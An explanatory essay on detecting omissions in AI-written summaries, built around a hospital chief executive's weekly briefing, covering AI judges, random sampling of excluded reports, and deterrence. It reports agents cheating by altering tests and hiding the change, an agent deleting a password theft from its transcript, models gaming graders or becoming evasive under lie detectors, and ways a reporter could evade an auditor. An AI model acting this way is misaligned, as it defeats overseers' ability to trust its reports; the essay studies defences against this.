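The best ordinary judge missed this omission. A physician reviewed this note and nine others on which that judge and the fact-by-fact procedure disagreed, without knowing which conclusion came from which system, and sided with the fact-by-fact procedure every time. But the physician co-wrote the study, and its authors work for a company that sells evaluation tools.

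Giving the judge a list of facts helped, but requiring a separate answer for each fact helped more. In the smaller test, giving an ordinary judge the list but asking for one overall score raised its paired result on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. Requiring separate answers raised it to 0.79.

How the software combines those answers also affects how many flawed notes it catches. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes the percentage of listed facts that a note contains, which averaged 95.3% for intact notes and 92.9% for flawed ones. A cutoff on this percentage caught 7.6% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the intact ones. With the same answers and the same false-alarm rate, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% of the flawed notes.

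The single-call method came from one of GEPA's prompts, with instructions to list the facts and then check them. The prompt had failed during the search because the researchers had turned off the model's reasoning, so the model could not follow the instructions. With reasoning on, the method caught more omissions than the longer procedure and cost about five cents a note instead of 45. But it flags omissions only with a score below ten, so someone still has to find what is missing.

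### What a flag is worth

Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes contain an omission. At the rates above, the longer procedure would flag about 49 of them and 22 of the intact notes, so roughly seven in ten flags would be right. Of the notes it did not flag, 16% would contain an omission, compared with 20% of all notes before the audit. With the single call, six in ten flags would be right, and 14% of the unflagged notes would contain an omission. Flagged notes are therefore worth checking, but the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that a note is complete.

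People miss many omissions too. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of factual errors. In another study, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that AI judges are unusual in being so much worse at catching omissions than other errors.

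The researchers also ran their methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. The longer procedure flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 22.4% of those in which earlier checks had found nothing wrong. For the single call, the figures were 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier checks missed. But a cutoff that works on test notes can still produce far too many flags on real ones. With a stricter cutoff, the single call flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of the others.

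The longer procedure's explanations were more reliable. Of the 45 notes it correctly flagged, 34 had a warning that appeared to name the missing fact that the earlier checks had verified.

### Deciding what is important

Omissions are much harder to grade in a briefing than in a clinical note. A good clinical note contains most of the facts on the list, so a missing fact is already suspicious. The hospital briefing leaves out 950 of 1,000 reports, 944 of them rightly and six wrongly. The incident database supplies the list, so the auditor mainly has to decide which of the missing reports are material. If it wrongly graded 2% of the 944 as material, the chief executive would receive about 19 false alarms and at most six real omissions, which is more than they have time to read.

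Without guidance, models hardly agree on which details are important. Fox and colleagues had two successive models from one developer grade the same 171 details. The models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. One model called 52 details supporting, and the other called 37 of those critical.

The researchers then wrote a rubric, which works through these questions in order:

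1. Would the next clinician plausibly do something different because of the error? If so, it is critical.
2. Does the error remove a safety net or create a hidden risk? If so, it is also critical.
3. Does it materially weaken the note as a record? If so, it is supporting.
4. If none of these applies, it is peripheral. A grader torn between two grades picks the lower.

Using this rubric, two models from different developers agreed with a kappa of 0.66 on 683 details. This result is not directly comparable to the original one, because both the models and the set of details changed. In a test closer to the original, models using the rubric agreed with a kappa of 0.50 to 0.56, which is still a large improvement.

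Agreement doesn't guarantee that the grades are right. The physician author blindly regraded ten facts that the procedure had graded critical and marked absent, and agreed that only one was critical. After seeing more context, the physician agreed on six and considered all ten clinically material. An independent clinician who applied the rubric to other findings matched the existing grade on nine of 12 and was one grade away on the other three.

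A rubric for the hospital briefing could ask, "Would this incident plausibly change whether we let the software do more scheduling?" The chief executive should write or approve it, because whoever defines importance largely decides what the audit can find. If the threshold for importance were too low, the chief executive would get too many warnings. When Fox and colleagues also let supporting facts trigger a flag, detection rose to 59.0%, but the procedure flagged 35.7% of the intact notes.

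### Omissions that leave a trace

Both methods fail when the note still mentions the missing fact elsewhere. In one example, the physical examination section no longer recorded a finding, but the doctor's overall impression still referred to it. The longer procedure flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single call flagged four, about as often as it flagged intact notes. The single call caught 53.3% of the omissions that left no trace and 27.9% of those that left a fragment.

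These omissions do less harm because someone who reads the whole note may still find the fact. But the fact was usually under a different heading, where a doctor in a hurry might not look. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately. In a briefing, the auditor could check both whether an incident appears and whether it appears under the decision it affects.

Unlike the single call, the longer procedure is poor at detecting additions and alterations, because a note can contain every fact on the list along with several false ones. The hospital group would still need to compare the briefing's claims with their sources.

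### Reviewing an answer key

Omissions are hard to find in much simpler material too. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models review answer keys, which are lists of all the acceptable answers to a question. Each key listed words with a given meaning, and the models could add or remove entries. The researchers had added two wrong words to some lists, removed two correct words from others and left the rest unchanged.

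| Reviewer | Planted extras caught | Planted gaps filled | Unneeded additions per untouched list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught extra words six to seven times as often as missing ones. The largest model found more of the missing words, but mostly because it suggested many more words. Some of the suggestions counted as unneeded may have been valid, since the dictionary behind the lists was incomplete.

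To rule this out, Chen and colleagues used unambiguous rules, such as "contains a double letter", and showed the reviewer all 15 candidate words. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the planted extras and 64% of the planted gaps, but it also proposed removing words from 64% of the untouched lists and adding words to 54% of them. Its detection rate therefore exceeded its false-alarm rate by 30 percentage points for extras but only nine for gaps, and the nine-point difference could be due to chance. A vendor's advertised detection rate for an auditor is of little use without the false-alarm rate.

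Repeated review of this kind can make a list more accurate without making it more complete, because each round removes wrong entries, which the reviewer can see, but does not add missing ones. The same could happen to a briefing that passes through several fact-checkers.

Three small Qwen models did much better at writing a rule than at listing everything that satisfies it. They scored between 0.26 and 0.48 out of 1 when listing the matching words, but at least 0.98 when writing the rule as a short program. If the incident database has a field for extra treatment, ordinary software should find every report with that field checked. The auditor can then concentrate on incidents that require judgment.

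### People with AI critics

An earlier OpenAI study also used a model to find gaps in summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model to criticize summaries that answered a question about a short text. People then looked for flaws in these summaries, either alone or with eight suggestions from the model.

People who saw the model's suggestions found about 50% more flaws in the summaries than people who didn't. Most of the model's criticisms were about something the summary had left out. About the same share of criticisms were valid with the model (71%) as without it (73%), so people were not simply accepting whatever it suggested.

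Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading. Their writers had planted a flaw that was meant to be hard to find and had recorded it for the researchers. People working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and people using the model found it 45% of the time.

This success is compatible with the poor results of AI judges because the critic proposed specific flaws and a person decided which were real, so the model could be wrong fairly often and still help. A suggestion that the summary should mention the scheduling complaints, for example, gives the person something definite to check. Reading eight suggestions takes time, though, and the participants had no time limit.

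### When the reporter is hiding something

Even with the critic's help, people in the OpenAI experiment missed more than half of the planted flaws. Fox and colleagues tested their methods on omissions made by deleting facts, not by a writer trying to get past an auditor, so the methods would probably do worse against concealment.

A reporter could exploit auditors' difficulty with partial mentions by writing, "Staff raised several scheduling matters, which managers are addressing." An auditor that asks only whether the briefing mentions scheduling would accept this. It would do better to ask whether the chief executive could tell from the briefing that a patient waited four hours for emergency surgery.

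If the auditor lists and grades the incidents before it sees the briefing, the reporter can't use reassuring language to influence which ones the auditor considers important. The reporter could still influence the later comparison, so the auditor should have to quote the sentence that conveys each incident it marks as present. Software can confirm that the quotation appears in the briefing, but someone may have to judge whether it describes the incident adequately.

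The hospital group should also avoid training the reporter to receive fewer flags from the auditor. That would reward the reporter for reporting more, but also for leaving out whatever the auditor tends to miss. Having people read a random sample of the omitted reports would help reveal omissions the auditor missed.

### When the auditor has the same blind spots

If the reporter and the auditor both treat scheduling complaints as routine grumbling, the reporter will leave them out and the auditor will rate them immaterial. As with summarizers, using an auditor from another developer helps only partly.

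The clinical study could have had a hidden problem of this kind, because the model that listed facts for the longer procedure had also produced the lists used to build the test. A fact that it habitually overlooked would never count as an omission. To check this, Fox and colleagues had the model list the facts in consultations for which people had already written lists. It recovered 646 of the 650 facts on those lists. This is good evidence that the model overlooks little in a short transcript, but the check did not test whether it grades importance correctly.

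In the OpenAI experiment, the critic model had also written some of the summaries. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could recognize some flawed answers but not explain what was wrong with them, and no clear evidence that this gap was smaller in larger models. An auditor may therefore have some indication that a summary omits something even when it can't say what.

The hospital group can test its auditor by planting omissions, as the researchers did. Staff could take past briefings that reported a material incident, delete every mention of it and see whether the auditor detects the omission. They should compare its results for scheduling complaints and other incidents of similar seriousness. If it catches 60% of omitted medication errors but 10% of omitted scheduling problems, a person should take over the scheduling reports.

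### When the source pool is incomplete

An omission audit can't recover information that was never in the source material. If a nurse doesn't report a double-booked operating room, the briefing may accurately summarize all the incident reports and still leave the chief executive unaware of the problem.

Better models would not remove this limit. Chen and colleagues point out that even a reviewer that perfectly judged every item it was shown could not confirm that an unknown list was complete. The reviewer would have to check every possible item or have independent information about what the list should contain.

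A count from another source can reveal a gap in the reports, but not what is missing. Suppose the scheduling software's log shows 40 double bookings in a week, but the incident database has reports of only 25. Some of the other 15 may have caused no trouble, but an assistant can now ask about those operations. Pharmacy records, patients' complaints and insurance claims could serve the same purpose for other incidents, as long as the AI system under review can't edit them.

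## Auditing a random sample of what was left out

An AI auditor can overlook the same kinds of incident as the reporter. A person who reads a random selection of the omitted reports doesn't rely on any system's idea of what matters, so they can come across problems that nobody thought to look for. They can also estimate how many material reports the briefing left out. Each week, the hospital group could do the following:

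1. The reporter finishes the briefing and lists the numbers of the 50 incident reports it used.
2. Software that the reporter can't influence picks 100 of the other 950 at random.
3. A senior nurse reads them and marks each one material or immaterial, using the chief executive's written standard.
4. An assistant divides the number of material reports by 100 and multiplies by 950.

If the nurse finds one material report among the 100 sampled, the estimate is 9.5 omissions, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 50.

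### The elusion test

Lawyers already use this method in American lawsuits, where each side has to hand over relevant documents from collections that can run to millions. They usually use software or search terms to choose which documents to review. They then read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate *elusion*, the share of those documents that are relevant.

In *City of Rockford, et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc., et al* (2018), a dispute over the price of a drug, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois considered whether the two sides should check a random sample of the documents that a keyword search left out. The drug company objected to the expense but offered no evidence of it, and the court found the test reasonable and proportionate. The plaintiffs had proposed a sample large enough for 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points,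 which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) puts at 2,399 documents.

For a large collection, the sample needed for a two-point margin hardly depends on the collection's size, so 2,399 documents can be enough for millions. A small pool requires reading a much larger share, which for the 950 unused incident reports would be about 680.

Courts don't always require the test. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) describes an antitrust case against LinkedIn, which was using a generative AI tool to pick out relevant documents. The judge declined to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in the documents LinkedIn produced. That condition is hard to meet, since an elusion estimate could itself reveal a deficiency. The chief executive is in a better position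 than the plaintiffs, because the reporter works for the hospital group and nobody has to justify the test to a court.

### Low elusion and missing documents

A low elusion rate can make a bad review look good. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, give an example with a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The review discards 900,000. Only 5% of those are relevant, but that is 45,000 documents, so the review has found 55% of the relevant material. The hospital briefing had an elusion rate of 0.6% (6 in 950), yet it left out 30% of the material reports.

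It also matters which discards the sample comes from. A federal court order, Gilbert's *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), sets out a protocol that other courts have since adopted. It requires three random samples: 500 documents that the review marked relevant, 500 that a person marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that software excluded before anyone read them. An expert then judges all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* shows why the three samples are necessary, using invented numbers:

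| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Marked irrelevant by a person | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Someone who sampled only the unread documents would assume that the reviewers had made no mistakes and conclude that the review had found 76% of the relevant documents (250,000 of 330,000). Using all three samples, the estimate is 37% (225,000 of 605,000).

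Something similar happened in a real comparison by the law firm Redgrave, described in Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*. A team of 24 reviewers using older software sampled its discards in the standard way and found nothing relevant, which implied that it had caught 100% of the relevant documents. A blind random sample of the whole collection put the figure at 64%, because the standard check did not cover relevant documents that the reviewers had wrongly rejected. The hospital group should likewise sample from all 950 unused reports, including any that a filter removed before the AI system read them.

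Under Gilbert's order, finding 70% to 80% of the relevant documents is consistent with an adequate review. The hospital briefing conveyed 14 of 20 material reports, or 70%, so it would just qualify. But adequacy also depends on the nature of the missing documents, which here include the scheduling complaints.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the nurse reads 100 reports and finds nothing material. If a share π of the unused reports were material, the chance of this would be about (1 − π)^100. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the general method, which is to find the π that makes this chance equal to 5%:

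(1 − π)^n = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, if n randomly chosen items contain no omission, the 95% upper bound on the omission rate is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use this rule when a side effect never appears in a trial. By the same rule, a clean sample of 100 leaves room for an omission rate of up to 3%, or about 28 of the 950 reports, although the true number is six.

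A random sample of 100 reports is also quite likely to include none of the six, since the chance of including at least one is 49%. To raise that chance to 95%, the nurse would have to read 373 reports, which would take more than six hours at a minute each.

If the pattern of omissions is steady, repeated sampling helps much more than one large audit. If the briefing leaves out six material reports every week, weekly samples of 100 will find at least one within five weeks about 96% of the time. If all five samples are clean, they can be treated as one sample of 500 under the rule of three, which lowers the bound to 0.6%, or about six reports a week. Repetition doesn't help with a serious incident that the briefing omits only once, because the chance of drawing that report is about one in nine and the next week's sample comes from a different pool.

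The group must also not redraw a sample until it gets a clean one. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that legal reviews look more complete than they are when reviewers follow the common practice of checking an estimate after every batch and stopping the first time it reaches the target. If there were six omissions and the hospital group corrected none of them, it would still have an 88% chance of getting a clean sample within three tries. It should decide on the sample size beforehand and keep every result.

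### Random samples and risky categories

Someone who read the 25 reports about the AI system's own decisions would find five of the six omissions in 25 minutes. A random sample of 25 reports from the whole pool would turn up an average of 0.16 omissions. When a principal knows which category of reports involves a conflict of interest for the reporter, and that category is small, someone should read every report in it.

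But this approach depends on knowing where to look. It would never find the sixth omission, the night when every call bell on Ward 3 failed, and the nurse can't use its results to estimate how much is missing elsewhere. With time for 100 reports, the nurse could read all 25 about scheduling and a random 75 of the other 925. The nurse would have only an 8% chance of finding the call-bell report in a given week, but would eventually find a ward with recurring problems.

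Risk-based checking also goes wrong if the reporter can influence what looks risky. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, using models that had to report how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. An auditor could check only some of these claims, by changing one part at a time and seeing whether the answer changed. If the auditor concentrated on the parts a model had called important, the parts it had called irrelevant mostly went unchecked. The checks were noisy, so even an honest claim that a part was important could lose points.

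A simulated agent that maximized its score reported 37% of the influences as zero under this rule. When the auditor spread 10% of the checks evenly over all the parts, regardless of what the report said about them, about 98% of the agent's reports were truthful. Five real language models made the same switch when they saw a table of the payoffs, but adapted much less when they had to work out the incentive themselves. A hospital group that checked only the briefing's citations would create a similar incentive, and checking even a small random sample of the unused reports would reduce it.

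### When concealment stops paying

An audit may also discourage omissions that it doesn't catch. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for an AI system that reports to a checker. Suppose the system gains V if it gets away with a misleading report and loses L if the checker catches it, which happens with probability p. Ignoring any difference in effort, misleading the checker stops paying when

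p(V + L) > V

In words, the chance of detection times the system's total loss if caught, including the gain itself, must exceed the gain. A random sample of 100 has a 43% chance of including at least one of the five scheduling reports, so L would have to be more than 1.3 times V. If the system hid only one report, the chance would fall to 10.5% and L would have to be at least 8.5 times V. If somebody reads every scheduling report, the system can't expect to gain anything, and even a small penalty is enough to deter it.

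In one experiment, frequent audits with a mild penalty worked better than rare audits with a huge one, although the formula suggests they should work equally well. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained a small model to please an automated grader with exploitable weaknesses. They audited some answers with better graders and penalized the model for points it hadn't earned, keeping the audit rate times the penalty constant. When they audited 20% of answers with a mild penalty, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 71.4% of the time. Auditing 2% with a penalty ten times as large gave 67.2%, hardly better than the 66.6% with no audits. The researchers attribute part of the difference to rare, enormous penalties disrupting training.

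They also compared random audits with ones that targeted suspicious answers, and found that each audit was about equally effective. Under targeting, slightly more answers than expected scored just below the level that triggered an audit. This could mean that the model was learning to avoid audits, though the difference from random audits could be due to chance. How penalties are applied may matter too. In the simulated marketplace in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), AI sellers misbehaved less when every excess complaint lowered their reputation than when they were penalized only after complaints crossed a threshold. Both experiments concerned what the systems said, not what they left out, so they are indirect evidence about briefings.

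### What a penalty is for an AI system

An AI system has no salary to lose, but the hospital group could replace it, take the scheduling away from it, or have its developer retrain it on the omissions the nurse found. Replacing the system or reducing its autonomy protects the chief executive even if the prospect doesn't change the system's behavior, but it works as a deterrent only if the system anticipates these measures and acts to avoid them.

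Penalties can also encourage omissions. If the group takes scheduling away from a system whenever a complaint reaches the chief executive, a system trying to keep the work has a strong incentive to leave complaints out and little more to lose if someone finds them. The penalty for an omitted complaint should therefore be clearly heavier than for a reported one.

Retraining a system to be honest can instead teach it to evade detection. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) examined training in which a lie detector flags a model's false answers. Some models learned to give evasive or partly true answers, which the detector rated as much less likely to be lies. The paper concludes that such training is safest when the detector is very accurate and the model stays close to an honest starting point.

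By that standard, a random sample of 100 is a poor detector, since it misses any particular omission about 90% of the time. But it has one advantage over a lie detector, because clever wording can't keep an unused report out of the sample. The reporter could still learn to mention each complaint so vaguely that the report counts as used, so the nurse should also check some of the reports that the briefing supposedly conveys. The group should keep part of its audit results out of training so that it can tell whether omissions have become rarer or just harder to find.

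### A record that agents can't edit

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested cheating, deterrence and disclosure together. Coding agents worked on tasks in which a test contradicted the instructions, so they could pass only by cheating. Software outside the agents' reach kept a digitally signed log of every command and reran the tests on a protected copy of the work.

In a pilot with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, the agent never hid a failure in 36 runs. In nine of those runs, it changed the contradictory test and then declared the job done. This would have looked dishonest from the log alone, but the agent's reports disclosed the change. An auditor therefore needs to compare the log with the report before calling something concealment.

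Of the larger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 39 of 180 runs, Opus 5.5 in five of 180 and Haiku 5.5 in two of 120. They always did it by bending the program to fit the faulty test. Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and repeated 60 of the tasks:

| Added sentence | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
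| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

None of the sentences noticeably reduced honest work on solvable tasks. Sonnet also did not start hiding its cheating. When Ghosh gave it an extra tool and falsely said that the tool's use was not recorded, Sonnet cheated on four of the 60 tasks but never used that tool to cheat.

These results don't fit the deterrence formula very well. No sentence mentioned a penalty, and the most effective one didn't mention an observer, so Sonnet may have responded to a reminder of what was expected rather than to the risk of getting caught. The chief executive could easily add "Include complaints about your own scheduling" and "A person will read a sample of what you leave out". The executive should mean both, and the group should still check whether they work.

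Asking was even more effective at getting agents to admit what they had done. While working, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats. When Ghosh asked for a final report that included anything the user should know, the three models disclosed all 55 of their cheats. The agents in OverclaimBench were less forthcoming when asked about the scope of their reviews, perhaps because a special case that an agent has just written is easier to report than a file it never opened. Asking can usefully supplement sampling but can't replace it, because a reporter can't admit to omitting an incident whose importance it didn't recognize.

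An AI judge caught all 55 cheats, even when it read only the final reports, while fixed rules applied to the log and the changed files caught 27. The log was more useful for events that left no other trace. In three runs, Sonnet altered the impossible test, ran it and then restored it, so the finished files showed no sign of the change. In a demonstration with scripted agents, one agent stole a password and deleted the theft from its own transcript. A simple keyword checker reading the transcript missed the theft, but the signed log still contained it. Sonnet never tampered with its transcript in 40 runs where it could have. Ghosh recommends having a judge read the protected record rather than replacing the judge with rules.

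### The pool and the auditor

A random sample can represent only the pool it comes from. Gilbert's protocol assumes someone has already established that the collection is complete. ACEDS points out that losses at successive stages multiply: if search terms catch half of the relevant documents and the review finds 70% of those, the process finds 35% overall. The hospital group should therefore draw its sample from the original incident database, which the reporter can't edit, not from what the search tool passed on. It should save a copy of the week's reports when the briefing is due and pick the sample only after the briefing is final. If the reporter knew the 100 numbers in advance, it could include the material reports among them in the briefing and leave out other material reports.

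The auditor must not depend on the reporter either. The nurse shouldn't work for the manager who bought the scheduling software, or see the reporter's reasons for leaving a report out. In the Redgrave comparison, the expert reconsidered 151 documents after seeing the AI tool's reasoning, and changed his answer on 16. Cameron notes that nobody checked whether the tool had corrected him or merely persuaded him. The group should also mix some reports that the briefing used into the nurse's pile, because if she knows the AI system rejected every report in the pile, she may expect to find nothing.

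If an AI system does the reading instead, it should come from a different developer. Wang and colleagues found that automated graders gave slightly higher scores to models from their own family, although training did not make this favoritism worse. Ghosh's judge had a perfect record, but this is less reassuring because the judge was Sonnet 5.5, the same model that did most of the cheating.

Even an independent reader makes mistakes. The Redgrave expert had originally missed at least 12% of the relevant documents in his sample. If the nurse missed material reports at that rate, the weekly chance of finding one would drop from 49% to about 44%. False alarms would be a bigger nuisance, because a sample of 100 contains only 0.6 material reports on average. A nurse who wrongly marked 2% of the others as material would raise about three false alarms for every real omission. A second person should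 read each report the nurse marks before anyone takes it to the chief executive or penalizes the reporter.

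## What each safeguard costs a principal with little time

A nurse who reads 100 unused incident reports spends an hour and 40 minutes to save the chief executive from reading them. Every safeguard involves some trade like this, so a hospital group that wants to combine several needs to know whose time each one takes. The chief executive has ten minutes a week. Suppose they need three minutes to read a page, one to read an incident report, and two to deal with an alert about a possible omission. Reading the one-page briefing leaves them seven minutes.

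| Safeguard | Chief executive's minutes each week | Chief executive's minutes per alert | Work for others each week | What it fails to catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed selection criteria | 1 | None | 25 minutes to read the excluded scheduling reports | Reports misjudged under an honestly stated rule |
| Opening the sources | 1 per citation, 50 for all | None | 50 minutes if an assistant opens them instead | Anything the briefing doesn't cite |
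| Three independent summarizers | 0 | 2 | Up to 150 minutes to read reports that only one briefing used | Shared blind spots |
| Opposing cases | 3, when a decision is due | None | A few minutes to check quotations | Facts that suit neither side, and other subjects |
| One challenge | 0 | 2 | Occasional tests with planted omissions | Every omission except the one named |
| AI omission audit | 0 | 2, or 50 for all 25 flags | 25 minutes to screen the flags | Items the auditor also considers immaterial |
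| Random sample of 100 | 0 | 2 | 100 minutes for a nurse, plus a second reader | Any particular omission, nine times in ten |

These are rough estimates, and a complicated incident could easily double them. Seven minutes would cover the selection counts and three alerts, but only seven of the 50 citations. So the chief executive has time for most of these safeguards only if someone else does the reading and sends very few alerts.

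### When the pool grows

Suppose the group buys more hospitals and now receives 10,000 reports a week, of which 200 are material. Some safeguards take hardly any more of the principal's time. The selection counts still fit in a few lines, the opposing cases still fill one page, and the challenger still names one report, though identifying it now takes 14 yes-or-no answers instead of ten.

Other workloads grow in proportion. Reading every report about the AI system's own scheduling would take more than four hours instead of 25 minutes. An AI auditor that wrongly flags 2% of immaterial reports would raise nearly 200 false alarms a week. The AI systems would also have ten times as much to read, which would cost money but take no staff time.

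A random sample of 100 would estimate the omission rate about as well as before, but the chance that it includes any particular report would fall from one in nine to one in 100. The briefing would still take three minutes to read, but a page that draws on 50 reports can't describe 200 material incidents one by one, so even a fair briefing would omit more of them.

### Attention as the scarce resource

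Herbert Simon wrote in a 1971 essay that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload thoughts from Herb Simon*, 2015). *Information and Attention*, which applies Simon's ideas to 2025, gives its practical advice under the heading "Listen and Think More, Talk Less". By that standard, a challenger that reads 1,000 reports and names one makes better use of the chief executive's time than an auditor that reads the same reports and sends 25 flags, which take the executive 50 minutes to work through.

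Scarce attention also changes what a reporter gains by withholding information. Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, models a single sender who wants the reader to take some action regardless of the facts. The sender commits to a reporting policy in advance, and the reader, who knows the policy, decides how much effort to spend on the report. If readers' standards cluster around a typical value, no policy serves the sender better than *upper censorship*, in which the sender reports bad results exactly and lumps together all results above some threshold.

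In a simplified example, the scheduling software's safety score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, and the chief executive will expand the software's role only if they expect a score of at least 6. If the reporter always states the exact score, the executive expands the role 40% of the time. Suppose the reporter instead states scores below 2 exactly and otherwise writes "2 or better". Scores from 2 to 10 average 6, which just meets the threshold, so the executive expands the role 80% of the time. This includes cases where the score is 5, which would not have persuaded them if the reporter had stated it.

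However, this policy gives the chief executive no reason to read the report, which either confirms the refusal they would have chosen anyway or leaves them indifferent. If reading takes any effort, they will skip it and refuse. To keep their attention, the reporter has to raise the threshold, perhaps to 3, where the average is 6.5 and the policy succeeds 70% of the time. Dall'Ara proves that in a more general version of the model, too, the sender reveals more when reading takes a little effort. The reporter still hides the differences among favorable results, so a chief executive who reads "scheduling performed well" should ask for the figure.

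With two senders, inattention can lead to full disclosure. Jain and Whitmeyer (2020), in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, have in mind doctors choosing between two companies' drugs. They cite an estimate that a doctor would need 600 hours to skim a single month's research relevant to general practice. In their model, each drug is either good or bad, and each company decides how much evidence about its own drug to publish. The doctor can read as much or as little of this as she likes, one company at a time. If she starts with a probability μ that a drug is good and ends with a probability x, the reading costs her k(x − μ)², where k is the price of attention. Jain and Whitmeyer show that both companies can publish everything in equilibrium if k is above 1/2 and

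1/(4k) ≤ μ ≤ 1 − 1/(4k)

Suppose that μ is 1/2. If reading took the doctor no effort and both companies published everything, the doctor would read company A's file, learn for certain whether its drug was good, and prescribe company B's drug if it wasn't. Company A would win half the time. But it could do better by hiding just enough that the doctor could never be certain its drug was bad. The doctor would then go on to read company B's file, and would prescribe company A's drug if B's turned out to be bad. Company A's chance of winning would rise to nearly 75%, so full disclosure would not last.

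Now let k be 1. The doctor reads one file until she is either 25% or 75% sure that the drug is good, then chooses. She no longer opens the second file to resolve her remaining doubt. If company A withholds so much that its file can't bring her to either threshold, she can read company B's file to the same depth and is just as likely to choose correctly. Company A still wins half the time, so it gains nothing by withholding. A lone sender can profit from withholding because the reader has no other source, but an inattentive reader with two senders needs only one sufficiently informative file, which either sender can provide.

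The result is fragile. If attention takes little effort, with k at 1/2 or less, full disclosure is not an equilibrium. However much effort attention takes, there is also an equilibrium in which neither company publishes anything and the doctor doesn't look. Because the companies are promoting different products, the model fits advocates for rival scheduling systems better than a defender and a critic of the same one. Jain and Whitmeyer find that the case for disclosure is, if anything, stronger when the doctor can see, before she starts reading, how much each company has published. Software could similarly show the chief executive how much each advocate has disclosed.

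### When other people do the checking

The chief executive can leave most of the reading to staff and other AI systems, but someone must then summarize their findings. A nurse, an assistant and an AI auditor could easily produce several pages a week, and whoever shortens those pages decides what the chief executive learns about the audit. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) proposes as a law that "any attempt to control one complex organization tends to generate another."

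If each layer passes on 90% of the material items it receives, a fraction 0.9ⁿ of them remains after n layers.

| Layers between the source and the chief executive | Material items that arrive | Out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 18.0 |
| 2 | 81% | 16.2 |
| 3 | 73% | 14.6 |
| 5 | 59% | 11.8 |
| 7 | 48% | 9.6 |

Three careful layers therefore lose nearly as much as the original hospital briefing, which conveyed 14 of 20 items. Shared blind spots do less harm in a chain than among summarizers working side by side. If all three layers would omit the same two items, the first layer drops them, the others lose nothing more, and 18 items reach the principal. But a second chain with the same blind spot would not recover those two.

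Downs thought that distortion often accumulates as messages rise through a hierarchy, giving the people at the top a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Econlib's *Bureaucratic information gathering* adds that layers also make misunderstandings harder to clear up, because questions have to travel through them too. It argues that a larger bureaucracy gathers more information but transmits it less reliably, which implies a best size.

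Downs's work on human organizations describes three devices that help. Two appear in the 1964 paper, which previews the theory in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). One device, overlapping channels, lets people at the top check how much the official channel distorts, though the overlap looks wasteful. If the chief executive has two independent three-layer chains, any given item arrives through at least one of them 93% of the time. Patients' complaints could serve as the second chain for incidents that the wards also report.

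Bypassing intermediate levels is even more effective for the time it takes. If the nurse sends her findings straight to the chief executive, only one layer can filter out an item, instead of three. An audit should therefore never reach the chief executive through the system it audits.

The third device is to discount known biases. Downs wrote in his 1957 book on democracy, as quoted by the economics blogger DBx (2020), that people who rely on information selected by others must either share the selectors' principles or "know how their principles differ". Suppose that good news always gets through, but each of three layers passes on only 90% of bad news. In a week with ten good items and ten bad ones, a chief executive would see all ten good items and about seven bad ones. If they know that the combined rate for bad news is about 0.73, they can divide seven by that rate and infer that about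 three bad items are missing. That corrects their general impression, but it doesn't tell them what the missing items are, and they can learn the rate only if someone samples the sources.

### Where the regress can stop

The chain of auditors can end at the first layer whose findings the principal has time to read in full, because nobody then has to select among them. The nurse's sample of 100 reports contains 0.6 material ones on average, so she can send the chief executive every material report in full, along with the number of reports she read, and nobody needs to summarize them. The AI auditor's 25 flags are more than the chief executive has time to read, so someone has to choose among them.

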